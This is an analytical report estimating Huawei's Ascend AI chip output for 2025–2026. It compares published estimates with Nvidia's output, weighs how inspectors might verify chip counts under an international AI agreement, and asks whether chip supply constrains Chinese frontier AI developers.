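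Huawei's revenue figure may also leave out chips that it keeps for its own cloud business. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, and a transfer within a company need not count as a sale. In that case, dividing revenue by price would miss a large number of chips. But if the figure includes cabinets and networking equipment, some of the $12 billion didn't pay for chips, and the same calculation would overcount them.

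### Large orders

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to deploy at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. According to TechNode (2026), which summarises the report, DeepSeek intends to use them to run finished models and has no current plans to train on them. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan and that the site may not begin partial operations until late 2027 or early 2028.

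The fastest 950DT performs 1,034 TFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, according to Lockwood, so the order would provide at most:

160,000 × 1,034 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 84,000 H100e

That is about as much as Horinger has now. With the slowest version, the figure would be 65,000. Huawei's specifications imply 1.6 to 1.8 kW per chip, so the chips would need 250 to 290 MW. This fits reports that they would fill only part of a gigawatt-scale site.

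The order shows demand, which Huawei may take a long time to meet. Outlook Business, citing the same reporting, says that shortages of parts such as advanced memory could limit production of the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026, and that DeepSeek might wait more than a year. This possible limit is more useful than the order for checking production. It is consistent with Epoch AI's total of 320,000 950DTs for the year, but a figure nearer 200,000 would fit at least as well.

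Orders are a poor measure of deliveries. ByteDance ordered more than 100,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 but had received only about 30% of them when Reuters reported on the purchase, according to Wccftech's *ByteDance Reportedly Acquires 100,000 of Huawei’s Ascend 910B AI Chips*. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, a tenth of the September order. When chips are scarce, customers also have a reason to order more than they need, because they expect to receive only a fraction of what they order.

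A reported order is more convincing when the seller's accounts support it. Cambricon's filing shows that its largest customer provided 79.1% of its revenue in 2024. Press reports said ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s that year, which would be 80% of the roughly 25,000 that Epoch AI estimates Cambricon sold. The filing doesn't name the customer, but the percentages are so close that it is probably ByteDance. Huawei publishes nothing that would allow the same comparison for DeepSeek.

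Developers sometimes say how many chips they used, which is better evidence of deployment. The delivery and shopping company Meituan said it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Meituan didn't name the chip but said it had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800, so Cunningham concludes that it was probably the 64 GB Ascend 910B or something similar. He estimates that the training took about 1.7 million chip-days, or roughly 33 days on 50,000 chips. This makes Meituan's account plausible but doesn't confirm the number of chips, because Meituan didn't disclose how long the run took, and 25,000 chips could have done the same work in about 67 days.

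### Official totals of national computing power

The Chinese government sets targets for national computing power and sometimes announces totals. These might seem ideal for checking outside estimates, but they measure something else. Hanso (2025), in a paper on China's programme to build data centres in its western regions, gives a national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025, measured with 32-bit numbers (FP32). H100e compares speeds at 16 or 8 bits. The H100 reaches only 67 TFLOPS in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the choice of format changes the result about fifteenfold:

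300,000,000 TFLOPS ÷ 67 ≈ 4.5 million H100s at 32 bits

300,000,000 TFLOPS ÷ 989 ≈ 300,000 H100s at 16 bits

Neither result is a count of AI chips. Hanso's inventory for the same programme includes national supercomputing centres and hundreds of large general-purpose data centres. Much of their computing power comes from ordinary processors, which contribute little to AI training.

The second-hand figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for AI computing at the end of 2025 looks closer to outside analysts' estimates. If it refers to 16-bit computing, it equals 1.6 million H100e, not far from the 1.8 million total of ChinaTalk's median estimates for chips inside China. But even a confirmed 16-bit total would include both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, bought over several years. To test an estimate of Ascend production, analysts would need the government to break the total down by chip model and year of installation.

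## Combining the estimates and explaining why published totals differ

Published totals for the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 range from 200,000 to 1 million. Much of the spread comes from what each figure counts. Some count dies, some count only one model, and the lowest may leave out chips with foreign parts.

The lowest figure comes from the US government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing on 12 June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascends that year (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*; the official hearing record is U.S. House of Representatives, *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget*, 2025). About a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used the same number for a broader category, saying China could make about 200,000 advanced chips, such as those for AI training or smartphones (TrendForce,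 *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited*, 2025). That can't be literally true, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year and SMIC makes advanced chips for them.

Bloomberg's figures for 2026 are easy to misread. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story from September 2025, cites unnamed people who said Huawei planned to raise output to as many as 1.6 million dies. These were to go into 600,000 910Cs, with two dies each, and 100,000 units of a new chip with four:

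(600,000 × 2) + (100,000 × 4) = 1.6 million dies

The plan was therefore for 700,000 chips. It also included dies Huawei already had in stock, so it was not a forecast of SMIC's 2026 production.

For 2025, the same people spoke of up to 1 million dies. Huawei expected to have about 300,000 910Cs. It would sell 200,000 and keep the rest for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. At two dies each, those chips need 600,000 dies. If the other 400,000 dies went into single-die 910Bs, the total would be 700,000 chips. If Huawei used all 1 million dies in 910Cs, the total would be 500,000.

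Two other figures for 2025 are higher. The Japanese bank Mizuho estimated more than 700,000 Ascends, according to Wccftech. Nvidia told the US government that Huawei would sell 1 million, according to The Wire China, which reviewed Nvidia's report.

The table converts the main totals to finished chips and H100e, using 0.30 H100e for a 910B, 0.77 for a 910C and 0.5 for a 950. Epoch AI calculated its own H100e figures.

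| Year | Source and date | What it counts | Basis | Finished chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Kessler, June 2025 | Production capacity | Government assessment | Up to 200,000 | Up to 150,000 |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Chips shipped | Analysts' model | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| 2025 | Bloomberg, September 2025 | Up to 1 million dies | Unnamed people | 500,000–700,000 | 350,000–390,000 |
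| 2025 | McGuire, December 2025 | 910Cs produced | Median and aggressive assumptions | 400,000 and 800,000 | 310,000 and 620,000 |
| 2025 | Bernstein, cited by Epoch AI | 910Bs and 910Cs, 350,000 of each | Brokerage estimate | 700,000 | 375,000 |
| 2025 | Mizuho, 2025 | Ascend 910 series | Bank estimate | Over 700,000 | Mix not given |
| 2025 | Nvidia, 2025 | Chips sold | Other analysts' figures | 1 million | Mix not given |
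| 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 910Bs and 910Cs | Synthesis of other estimates | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 910Cs possible with CXMT's HBM | Analysts' model | 250,000–300,000 | 190,000–230,000 |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, September 2025 | Up to 1.6 million dies | Unnamed people | 700,000 | 510,000–620,000 |
| 2026 | McGuire, December 2025 | 910Cs and 950s, half each | Median and aggressive assumptions | 1 million and 2 million | 640,000 and 1.3 million |
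| 2026 | Wall Street Journal, cited by Epoch AI | Chips Huawei expected to ship | Press report | 1.5 million | Mix not given |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Chips produced | Model of memory supply | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Bloomberg's H100e range for 2026 is wide because the speed of the four-die chip is uncertain. The high end assumes that the chip's dies match the 910C's, and the low end assumes that Huawei replaced the chip with the 950DT.

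Most totals for 2025 fall between 700,000 and about 800,000 chips, but they differ more in computing power. Bernstein's chip count is only an eighth below Epoch AI's, but its H100e figure is almost 30% lower because it includes fewer 910Cs. That figure is well below Epoch AI's 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. Epoch AI deliberately gave more weight to Patel and colleagues' chip mix, but the interval looks too narrow given how far outside it a serious estimate falls.

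The forecasts for 2026 are much further apart, at 300,000 chips from Patel and colleagues and 1.5 million from Epoch AI, mainly because they count chips with different memory. Patel and colleagues counted only chips with memory from CXMT. Epoch AI also counted 750,000 950PRs that use no HBM and 510,000 chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Without those, its total would be 240,000, slightly below the older forecast, so the two nearly agree about Chinese HBM.

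### How an aggressive assumption became the estimate

In December 2025, McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, wanted to show that Huawei would trail Nvidia even if it made far more chips than publicly estimated. He assumed it made 800,000 chips in 2025 and called this "double the highest public estimates". Epoch AI later adopted 800,000 as its best estimate.

Both count finished Huawei chips, whoever made the dies, but they assume different models. McGuire's 800,000 are all 910Cs, while Epoch AI has about 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs:

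800,000 × 0.77 ≈ 616,000 H100e

(600,000 × 0.77) + (200,000 × 0.30) ≈ 522,000 H100e

McGuire's version has about 18% more computing power and needs 1.6 million dies instead of 1.4 million.

Little of the change came from new information about Huawei's factories. Patel and colleagues had published their figure of 805,000 three months before McGuire wrote, so 800,000 was not double the highest public estimate even then. McGuire says SemiAnalysis forecast only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025 because of the memory shortage. But the September report forecasts 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, after foreign memory has run out. He may have confused the two years or relied on a different SemiAnalysis publication.

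His other sources were Kessler, who gave a figure of 200,000, and people familiar with Huawei's plans, who gave 300,000 to 400,000. If those people were counting only 910Cs, as Bloomberg's 300,000 does, they left out hundreds of thousands of 910Bs. Kessler's figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, as Epoch AI suggests, in which case it is consistent with a much higher total.

Later evidence supports the higher number. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* cites the market research firm IDC's count of 1.65 million AI chips delivered by Chinese companies in 2025. The 812,000 chips that Tom's Hardware reports for Huawei would be about half of that.

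McGuire's argument doesn't depend on which figure is right. Even his aggressive case gave Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

The similar figures of 800,000, 805,000 and 1 million rely on overlapping sources, so they do not independently confirm one another. Epoch AI based its number of 910Cs mainly on Patel and colleagues' model. Nvidia's report contained no modelling of its own, according to The Wire China, and cited SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Morgan Stanley and the think tank CSIS. ChinaTalk's total for China reuses Epoch AI's data. If SemiAnalysis misjudged how many 910Cs Huawei could package, the error would carry over into several of these totals.

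A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that k estimates are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging them is then as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent estimates (5 ÷ 4.2), and a hundred would be equivalent to fewer than 1.3. The 0.8 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation between published Ascend totals. But another article that repeats the same model clearly adds very little information.

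The figure of 750,000 950PRs for 2026 comes from a March Reuters story, carried by RTHK (2026), that attributes it to two insiders. Tom's Hardware repeated the figure, and Epoch AI took it from Tom's Hardware. The Wall Street Journal's 1.5 million could come from the same internal plan. If so, the agreement between the two figures shows that the reporters described the plan correctly, but not that Huawei will carry it out.

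Misreadings can also make estimates appear to agree when they don't. In *invezz news on Huawei*, a post on a chip industry forum, a user called DanX quotes a report that Huawei was targeting 1.6 million Ascend "chips" in 2026 and adds that this is close to other reports. The number matches Bloomberg's count of dies, so the other reports may well have been versions of the same story. It also looks like good support for Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million, but Bloomberg's sources had described fewer than half as many chips.

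Counting the original sources of the estimates is therefore better than counting the publications that report them. The 2025 totals come from perhaps five sources: SemiAnalysis's model, the banks' and brokerages' estimates, people who know Huawei's plans, IDC's market count and the US government's assessment. Even these may overlap, since analysts and journalists often talk to the same suppliers.

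### Combining ranges by simulation

An estimator can also combine the inputs directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Huawei has enough processor dies for 1 to 4 million chips in a year and enough memory for 0.75 to 3 million, after packaging losses. If each range is a 90% interval, and the true value is equally likely to be at most half the midpoint or at least double it, the midpoints are 2 million and 1.5 million.

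Each round of a Monte Carlo simulation draws a value from each range and keeps the smaller. Five rounds might look like this, in millions of chips:

| Round | Dies allow | Memory allows | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Across many thousands of rounds, the median is 1.34 million, with a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.35 million. Using the smaller midpoint instead would give 1.5 million, which is too high because extra memory can't make up for missing dies, or the reverse. Memory is the limit in 69% of rounds, and the number of dies is the limit in the other 31%.

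The simulation also shows that memory is more worth investigating than dies. Learning that there was enough memory for exactly 1.5 million chips would shrink the interval for finished chips to between 1 and 1.5 million, while learning that there were enough dies for exactly 2 million would leave it at 0.75 to 2 million.

These results assume that the two inputs vary independently, but looser enforcement of the export controls could increase both. If they always rose and fell together, memory would be the limit in every round, and the result would go back to a median of 1.5 million with an interval of 0.75 to 3 million. Leaving such links out of a simulation can make the interval too narrow and the median wrong.

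Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 adds up the chips that each source of memory could support and assumes that Huawei has enough dies for all of them. That assumption is probably right, but an error in it could only make the total too high.

### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

For 2026, Epoch AI compares Huawei's 880,000 H100e with about 23 million for Nvidia:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, 1.5 million against 5.9 million, and each has on average about a seventh of the computing power. Huawei's share is at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

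Other measures change the share somewhat. By memory bandwidth, Epoch AI's mix of Ascend chips equals about 1.15 million H100s, or 5% to 6% of Nvidia's output. The share may be lower in actual use, because McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, while its peak speed suggests 77%.

Adding Google and Cambricon to the comparison between Nvidia and Huawei would widen the gap between the United States and China. McGuire estimates that Google's 2025 chips had 34% as much total computing power as Nvidia's, while adding 300,000 Cambricon chips would raise his high estimate for Huawei by only 12%.

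Epoch AI's interval may be too narrow, as its 2025 interval seems to be, so the table shows what would change if Huawei made twice as much and everything else stayed the same. It uses McGuire's scenario of 3 million H200 exports in a year, and the 620,000 to 720,000 H100e that SemiAnalysis's estimate of server smuggling through Southeast Asia implies for 2026.

| Conclusion | At 880,000 H100e | At 1.76 million H100e | Does it survive? |
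|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei is far behind Nvidia | 3.8% of Nvidia's output | 7.7% | Yes |
| 3 million H200s would exceed a year of Ascends | 3.4 times as much | 1.7 times | Yes |
| Smuggled chips nearly match Huawei's output | 70–82% of it | 35–41% | No |
| Huawei gets about 40% of its computing power from chips with foreign memory | 42% | 21–71% | Uncertain |

The range in the last row is wide because the foreign share depends on where the extra chips' memory comes from. If all of it is Chinese, the share halves. If all of it is smuggled, the share rises to 71%, which would mean that Huawei depends on enforcement failures even more than Epoch AI thinks. A higher total would therefore not show that China had become more self-sufficient.

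Doubling the estimate of Huawei's output also shortens the time that a large sale of foreign chips would matter. McGuire argues that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei's output grew by about two thirds from 2025 to 2026. At that pace, output doubles in about 16 months, so with the doubled estimate Huawei would reach 3 million H100e a year in early 2028 rather than mid-2029. Growth may slow once Huawei runs out of foreign memory.

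Epoch AI's 2026 estimate could also be too high. If the true figure were half as large, Huawei's output would be 440,000 H100e, less than the 530,000 Epoch AI estimates for 2025. That would overturn the more basic conclusion that output grew in 2026, and it would match the prediction by Patel and colleagues that output would fall without smuggled memory.

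## What inspection could verify if China agreed to it

All the estimates so far assume that China won't help. An international agreement to limit AI development would need more reliable numbers, because neither China nor the United States would accept limits while the other might be hiding chips. No such agreement exists, but researchers have described in some detail how inspectors could verify compliance with one.

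One example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop work on superintelligent AI. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and give the United States and China joint control of an inspectorate. Each country would have to keep any set of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, at a site open to inspection. The plan depends on governments being alarmed enough to let foreign inspectors into their most sensitive factories.

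### What each measure would show

Proposals for monitoring the chip supply mostly draw on the same five measures.

| Measure | What it would establish | Access it needs | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring factories and stocks | A list of sites and a starting total | Company records, then visits | Which plants make 7 nm chips, and with whose machines |
| Counting wafers | How many AI dies a factory makes | Production lines, test results, gates | Yield, process details, other customers' orders |
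| Tracking lithography tools and supplies | The most that factories could make | Toolmakers' sales records, machines in factories | Chinese toolmakers' progress, and shortages worth exploiting |
| Registering chips by serial number | Who owns each chip and where it is | Packaging plants, sales records | How much computing power each company or army has |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether the registered chips are there | Server halls, power meters | Customers, security arrangements, possibly models and data |

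Under the draft agreement, each country would have to submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days and update it every 90 days. Inspectors would also monitor the plants that make dies and HBM and those that package and test the chips. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

An inspection agreement would need to define "factory" carefully. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC buildings joined by a bridge, with an automatic overhead track that carries wafers between them. US regulators treat the buildings as separate factories and have put one on the Entity List. If China declared only one of the two, wafers could leave it over the bridge without passing the inspectors at the gate.

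Counting wafers at a declared plant looks practical. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests continuous video of key machines, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests examining samples partway through production. Inspectors could also learn how SMIC divides its wafers between phone chips and AI chips, which outsiders can only guess at. The two kinds of wafer look different because an Ascend 950 die is almost three times the size of a Kirin phone die.

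A wafer count still leaves room for cheating on yield. Suppose that a factory makes 10,000 wafers a month with 143 candidate dies on each, and reports a yield of 35% when it is really 40%:

10,000 × 143 × 0.05 ≈ 71,500 hidden dies a month

With two dies per chip and a packaging yield of 80%, that is about 340,000 chips a year. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the testing too, or see the rejected dies destroyed. The draft agreement has a similar rule for finished chips, which count as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed.

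Tracking chipmaking tools is harder in China than elsewhere. Many proposals rely on tracking EUV machines, but SMIC makes its 7 nm chips without them. Inspectors would have to track DUV machines instead, which ordinary factories use to make older chips. Foreign suppliers' sales records would independently check imported machines but not Chinese-made ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

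A chip register is useful only if inspectors can reliably match each entry to a physical chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the Supermicro smuggling case, in which US prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with fake serial-number stickers and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A secret key stored inside each chip would be harder to copy than a sticker. Inspectors would also need a good way to recognise AI chips. The draft suggests looking for large amounts of HBM, among other features, but Huawei's 950PR probably has no HBM.

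In a data centre, inspectors can count chips and compare the total with the site's metered power use. If the register lists 10,000 chips at 1.5 kW each and the site draws 20 MW instead of 15 MW, it may contain about 3,300 undeclared chips. The check works less well where old and new chips share a building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests examining data centres during construction to rule out hidden rooms. None of this requires access to the software. Verifying what the chips compute is much harder.

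### A factory that nobody declares

Counts at declared factories mean little if others operate in secret. Scher and Thiergart think a covert chip supply chain would be very difficult to build. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider covert factories for frontier AI chips infeasible today because of their size and complexity. But they base their wider case for monitoring production on its dependence on a few companies: TSMC for dies and packaging, three companies for HBM, and ASML for EUV machines. China has responded to export controls by building a supply chain that relies much less on those companies.

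Satellite images would probably reveal a new plant. The Financial Times used them to follow several chip factories in Guanlan, Shenzhen, where construction began in 2022, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*. The images alone could not show that Huawei operated one of the sites, so journalists also visited the area and relied on human sources to learn this.

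A line inside an older factory would be harder to find, because it needs no new building and its DUV machines have a legitimate use. At the yields assumed earlier, 3,000 wafers a month, or 0.6% of SMIC's total capacity, could make more than 700,000 chips of the 950's size in a year. Inspectors would need the right to enter, at short notice, factories that officially make only older chips. In the draft agreement, a council of the United States and China approves such challenge inspections and decides by consensus, which seems to let either country block an inspection of itself.

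Employees may be inspectors' best source of information. A person with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing a chip's design normally leaves records and needs several layers of approval. A hidden production line would also need engineers, packaging and memory, so more people would be in a position to reveal it. But a government could limit the work to a small, closely watched group, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how reliable whistleblower programmes are.

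### Stocks from before the agreement

Even if inspectors could watch every Chinese factory perfectly from the day an agreement took effect, they would not know how many dies those factories had already made. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges that chips already sold are considerably harder to track than new production, and unpackaged dies are harder still.

Take Huawei's die bank, which at the start of 2026 may have held anything from 400,000 dies to 2 million or more. If Huawei declared 400,000 and showed inspectors exactly that many, the count would match whether or not another 1.6 million lay elsewhere. Watching new production would not help, because SMIC's output would be the same in both cases. Hidden dies are also easy to store. At 665 mm² each and a typical wafer thickness of about 0.8 mm, 1.6 million of them contain less than a cubic metre of silicon, and they use no electricity.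 Packaged as 910Cs, they would provide:

1,600,000 ÷ 2 × 0.80 × 0.77 ≈ 490,000 H100e

That is more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

TSMC's records could show how many wafers of the foreign dies it made for Sophgo. No foreign company has similar records for SMIC's dies. Inspectors could study SMIC's production logs and interview its staff, but the Chinese government could influence both.

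A hidden die bank is less dangerous because the dies need memory to become usable chips. Turning 1.6 million dies into 910Cs would take 6.4 million HBM stacks and a lot of packaging capacity. If inspectors monitored the memory plants and packaging lines, China could use the dies only if it had also hidden the memory and somewhere to assemble the chips.

Finished chips need only a building and electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten found that public data links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and they guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. In a test they report, software searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. They equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100e, but Ascends use more power for the same computing. At 1.5 kW per 910C, a site reaches 10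 MW at about 5,000 H100e. Hiding 490,000 H100e at sites below 10 MW would therefore take about 100 sites, each with staff and a power supply. Deliberate concealment could hide larger sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden ones of up to 100,000 H100e.

A false first declaration would matter most in the first few years, when trust would also be weakest, and less as the hidden chips break down and newer ones outnumber them.

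### Why location checks on Nvidia chips don't solve this

The proposed US Chip Security Act would require a different kind of verification, in which exporters verify where their chips are, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on one way of doing so. In the leading method, trusted servers send a message to a chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a server receives the reply within two milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most about 200 km away.

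Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, although it reveals little while chips are in transit or storage. Critics worry about surveillance and back doors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies that chip companies already collect far more revealing data, such as power use, which could show when a customer is training a model.

The method could expose a smuggled Nvidia chip, but it can't show how many Ascends exist. Washington can impose conditions on Nvidia because Nvidia needs export licences, but Huawei needs no American permission to sell Ascends in China. Even if Huawei agreed to add the feature, it would control the secret keys and could copy them, so that a chip in one place could pass as a chip in another. Baker and colleagues list untrusted designers and manufacturers among the severe problems for checks built into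 chips, especially between the United States and China. They think inspecting the designs and the finished hardware might help.

Checking location would also help little with most Ascends, which are supposed to be in China. An inspector needs to count them, and a chip missing from the register would never receive a message, so it would not be counted. China could raise the same objections to American chips. Its internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20.

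### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Many proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA monitors more than 700 sites with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to the draft agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adapts the IAEA's methods to chip factories, with declared inventories, checks on building designs, instruments on the production line and monitors at the gates.

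Some features of chip factories make them easier to monitor than uranium enrichment plants. An advanced chip factory is huge, takes years to build and needs hundreds of specialised machines, while a centrifuge plant can fit in a modest building and uses little power. Fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips at 14 nm or below in 2023, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. Inspectors can also count individual chips, but they have to weigh and sample the uranium gas in an enrichment plant, which introduces some error. Chips become obsolete within years, while enriched uranium stays usable for much longer.

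Chip factories are harder to monitor for other reasons too. Detectors can pick up uranium because it is radioactive, but a die gives off nothing that distinguishes it from other silicon. An enrichment plant makes one kind of product, while SMIC's lines make phone and AI chips with the same machines. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving former missile factories. Those checks suited missiles, which can't fit in a small van, but a worker could carry an AI die out in a pocket.

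The nuclear record also shows the danger of relying on declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the IAEA's early safeguards focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though the weapons programmes involved all became known or ended before they produced a weapon. Later systems have had no known major failure. Their record is encouraging for chips only if an agreement lets inspectors search for undeclared sites from the start.

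### Readiness and objections

Most of the measures for counting chips are more mature than the others. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a chip register or begin inspecting factories in less than a year. The table gives their ratings, which they call rough and which assume strong political support.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting and monitoring chip factories | High | Under 1 year |
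| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Monitoring the gates of data centres | High | Under 2 years |
| Secure identity for each chip | High | 1–3 years |
| Tracking materials and components | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Checking location by signal delay | High | 2–4 years |

The main obstacle to counting chips is getting permission to enter, but some other checks also need technology that is still immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties, such as meters inside chips that record how much they compute, are the least mature. Such meters could take up to four years to develop and four more to spread widely. Ansari argues that inspectors need only be able to detect tampering, as in nuclear inspections, not prevent it. Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower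 programmes could start with little preparation, but that countries could probably evade the technical systems until researchers improve them.

China would have good reasons to refuse. The United States already uses information about Chinese factories to decide whom to sanction, so a list of 7 nm plants and their foreign machines would help it choose new targets. An agreement would probably have to limit how governments could use what inspectors learned, and China would have to trust them to respect those limits. Inspections would presumably also be mutual, so the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres and persuade Taiwan to open TSMC's factories. American companies would fear for their own secrets.

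Inspectors from neutral countries would reduce the risk of spying. But Baker and colleagues point out that a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services, which matter most for finding undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see sensitive code could live on site with limited contact with home. The draft agreement would allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence facilities. That might make the agreement easier to sign, but it would weaken inspection at some of the sites where each country would most suspect the other of cheating.

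Much of the research leaves these political questions open. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the approaches in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) as workable but expects severe political barriers in sensitive areas such as weapons. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want a global way to pause large training runs. They argue that credible mechanisms already exist, but they don't assume that governments are willing to use them.

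## Testing whether chip supply is what holds back Chinese frontier AI

Chip supply is a binding constraint on Chinese frontier AI only if Chinese developers would produce better models with more chips and everything else unchanged. The fact that they want more chips doesn't show this, because something else could be limiting their models first.

Whether chip supply holds back Chinese developers depends partly on which chips would be added, since a developer whose software runs only on Nvidia chips gains little from another 10,000 Ascends. Almost anyone could find a use for free chips, so in a fair test developers would pay the market price for the extra ones. The test also compares Chinese models with what the same developers could make with more chips, not with American models. A Chinese lab that had caught up with OpenAI could still be short of chips if more of them would have put it ahead.

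Developers use chips to run experiments before a large training run, to train their largest models, and to serve users. A shortage can limit one of these uses without limiting the others.

### Training the largest models

Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (one of the model's stored numbers) and each token (a piece of text). Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used. With 35 trillion tokens, roughly what Meituan reported for LongCat 2.0, the total would be:

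6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham puts it slightly higher, at 2.4 × 10²⁵, and estimates that about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs could finish the run in 90 days. That is 8% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so domestic supply does not rule out a model like K3. A model that took ten times as much computing would need 270,000 chips for 90 days, or 84% of the year's production. Domestic supply would then be a constraint unless Nvidia chips made up the difference.

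Meituan trained LongCat on 50,000 domestic chips, which shows that a large training run on Chinese hardware is possible. But LongCat needed less than half as much computing as K3, and Cunningham places it around the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

DeepSeek's reported failure to train R2 on Ascend chips is evidence about the chips' quality more than their number. If unstable software or slow connections kept stopping the run, more Ascends would not have fixed the problem, though Nvidia chips might have. If the report is accurate, it suggests that DeepSeek was short of Nvidia chips or that Beijing pressed it to use domestic ones, but it doesn't show that China had too few Ascends. The case is also poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman (2025) could find only unconfirmed rumours that DeepSeek had trained R2 on Ascends at all when they wrote *Why China isn’t about to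 leap ahead of the West on compute* in July 2025.

Moonshot's case comes closer to a real experiment. Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and those chips were vital to training K3, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that summarises reporting by The Information. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays the same reporting and calls the chips decisive. The November 2026 rule on remote access now threatens that supply. People familiar with the company told Reuters that if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Its next large model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027.

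If the same researchers with the same money take six months longer to produce a model because they have fewer chips, then chip supply is holding them back. But so far the delay is a forecast from unnamed people, and Moonshot would benefit if the US government believed that the rule was doing too much damage. Moonshot may also find other chips. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that the company is trying to rent more in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Renting in Europe would only partly help, because the rule applies there too.

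### Experiments and users compete for the same chips

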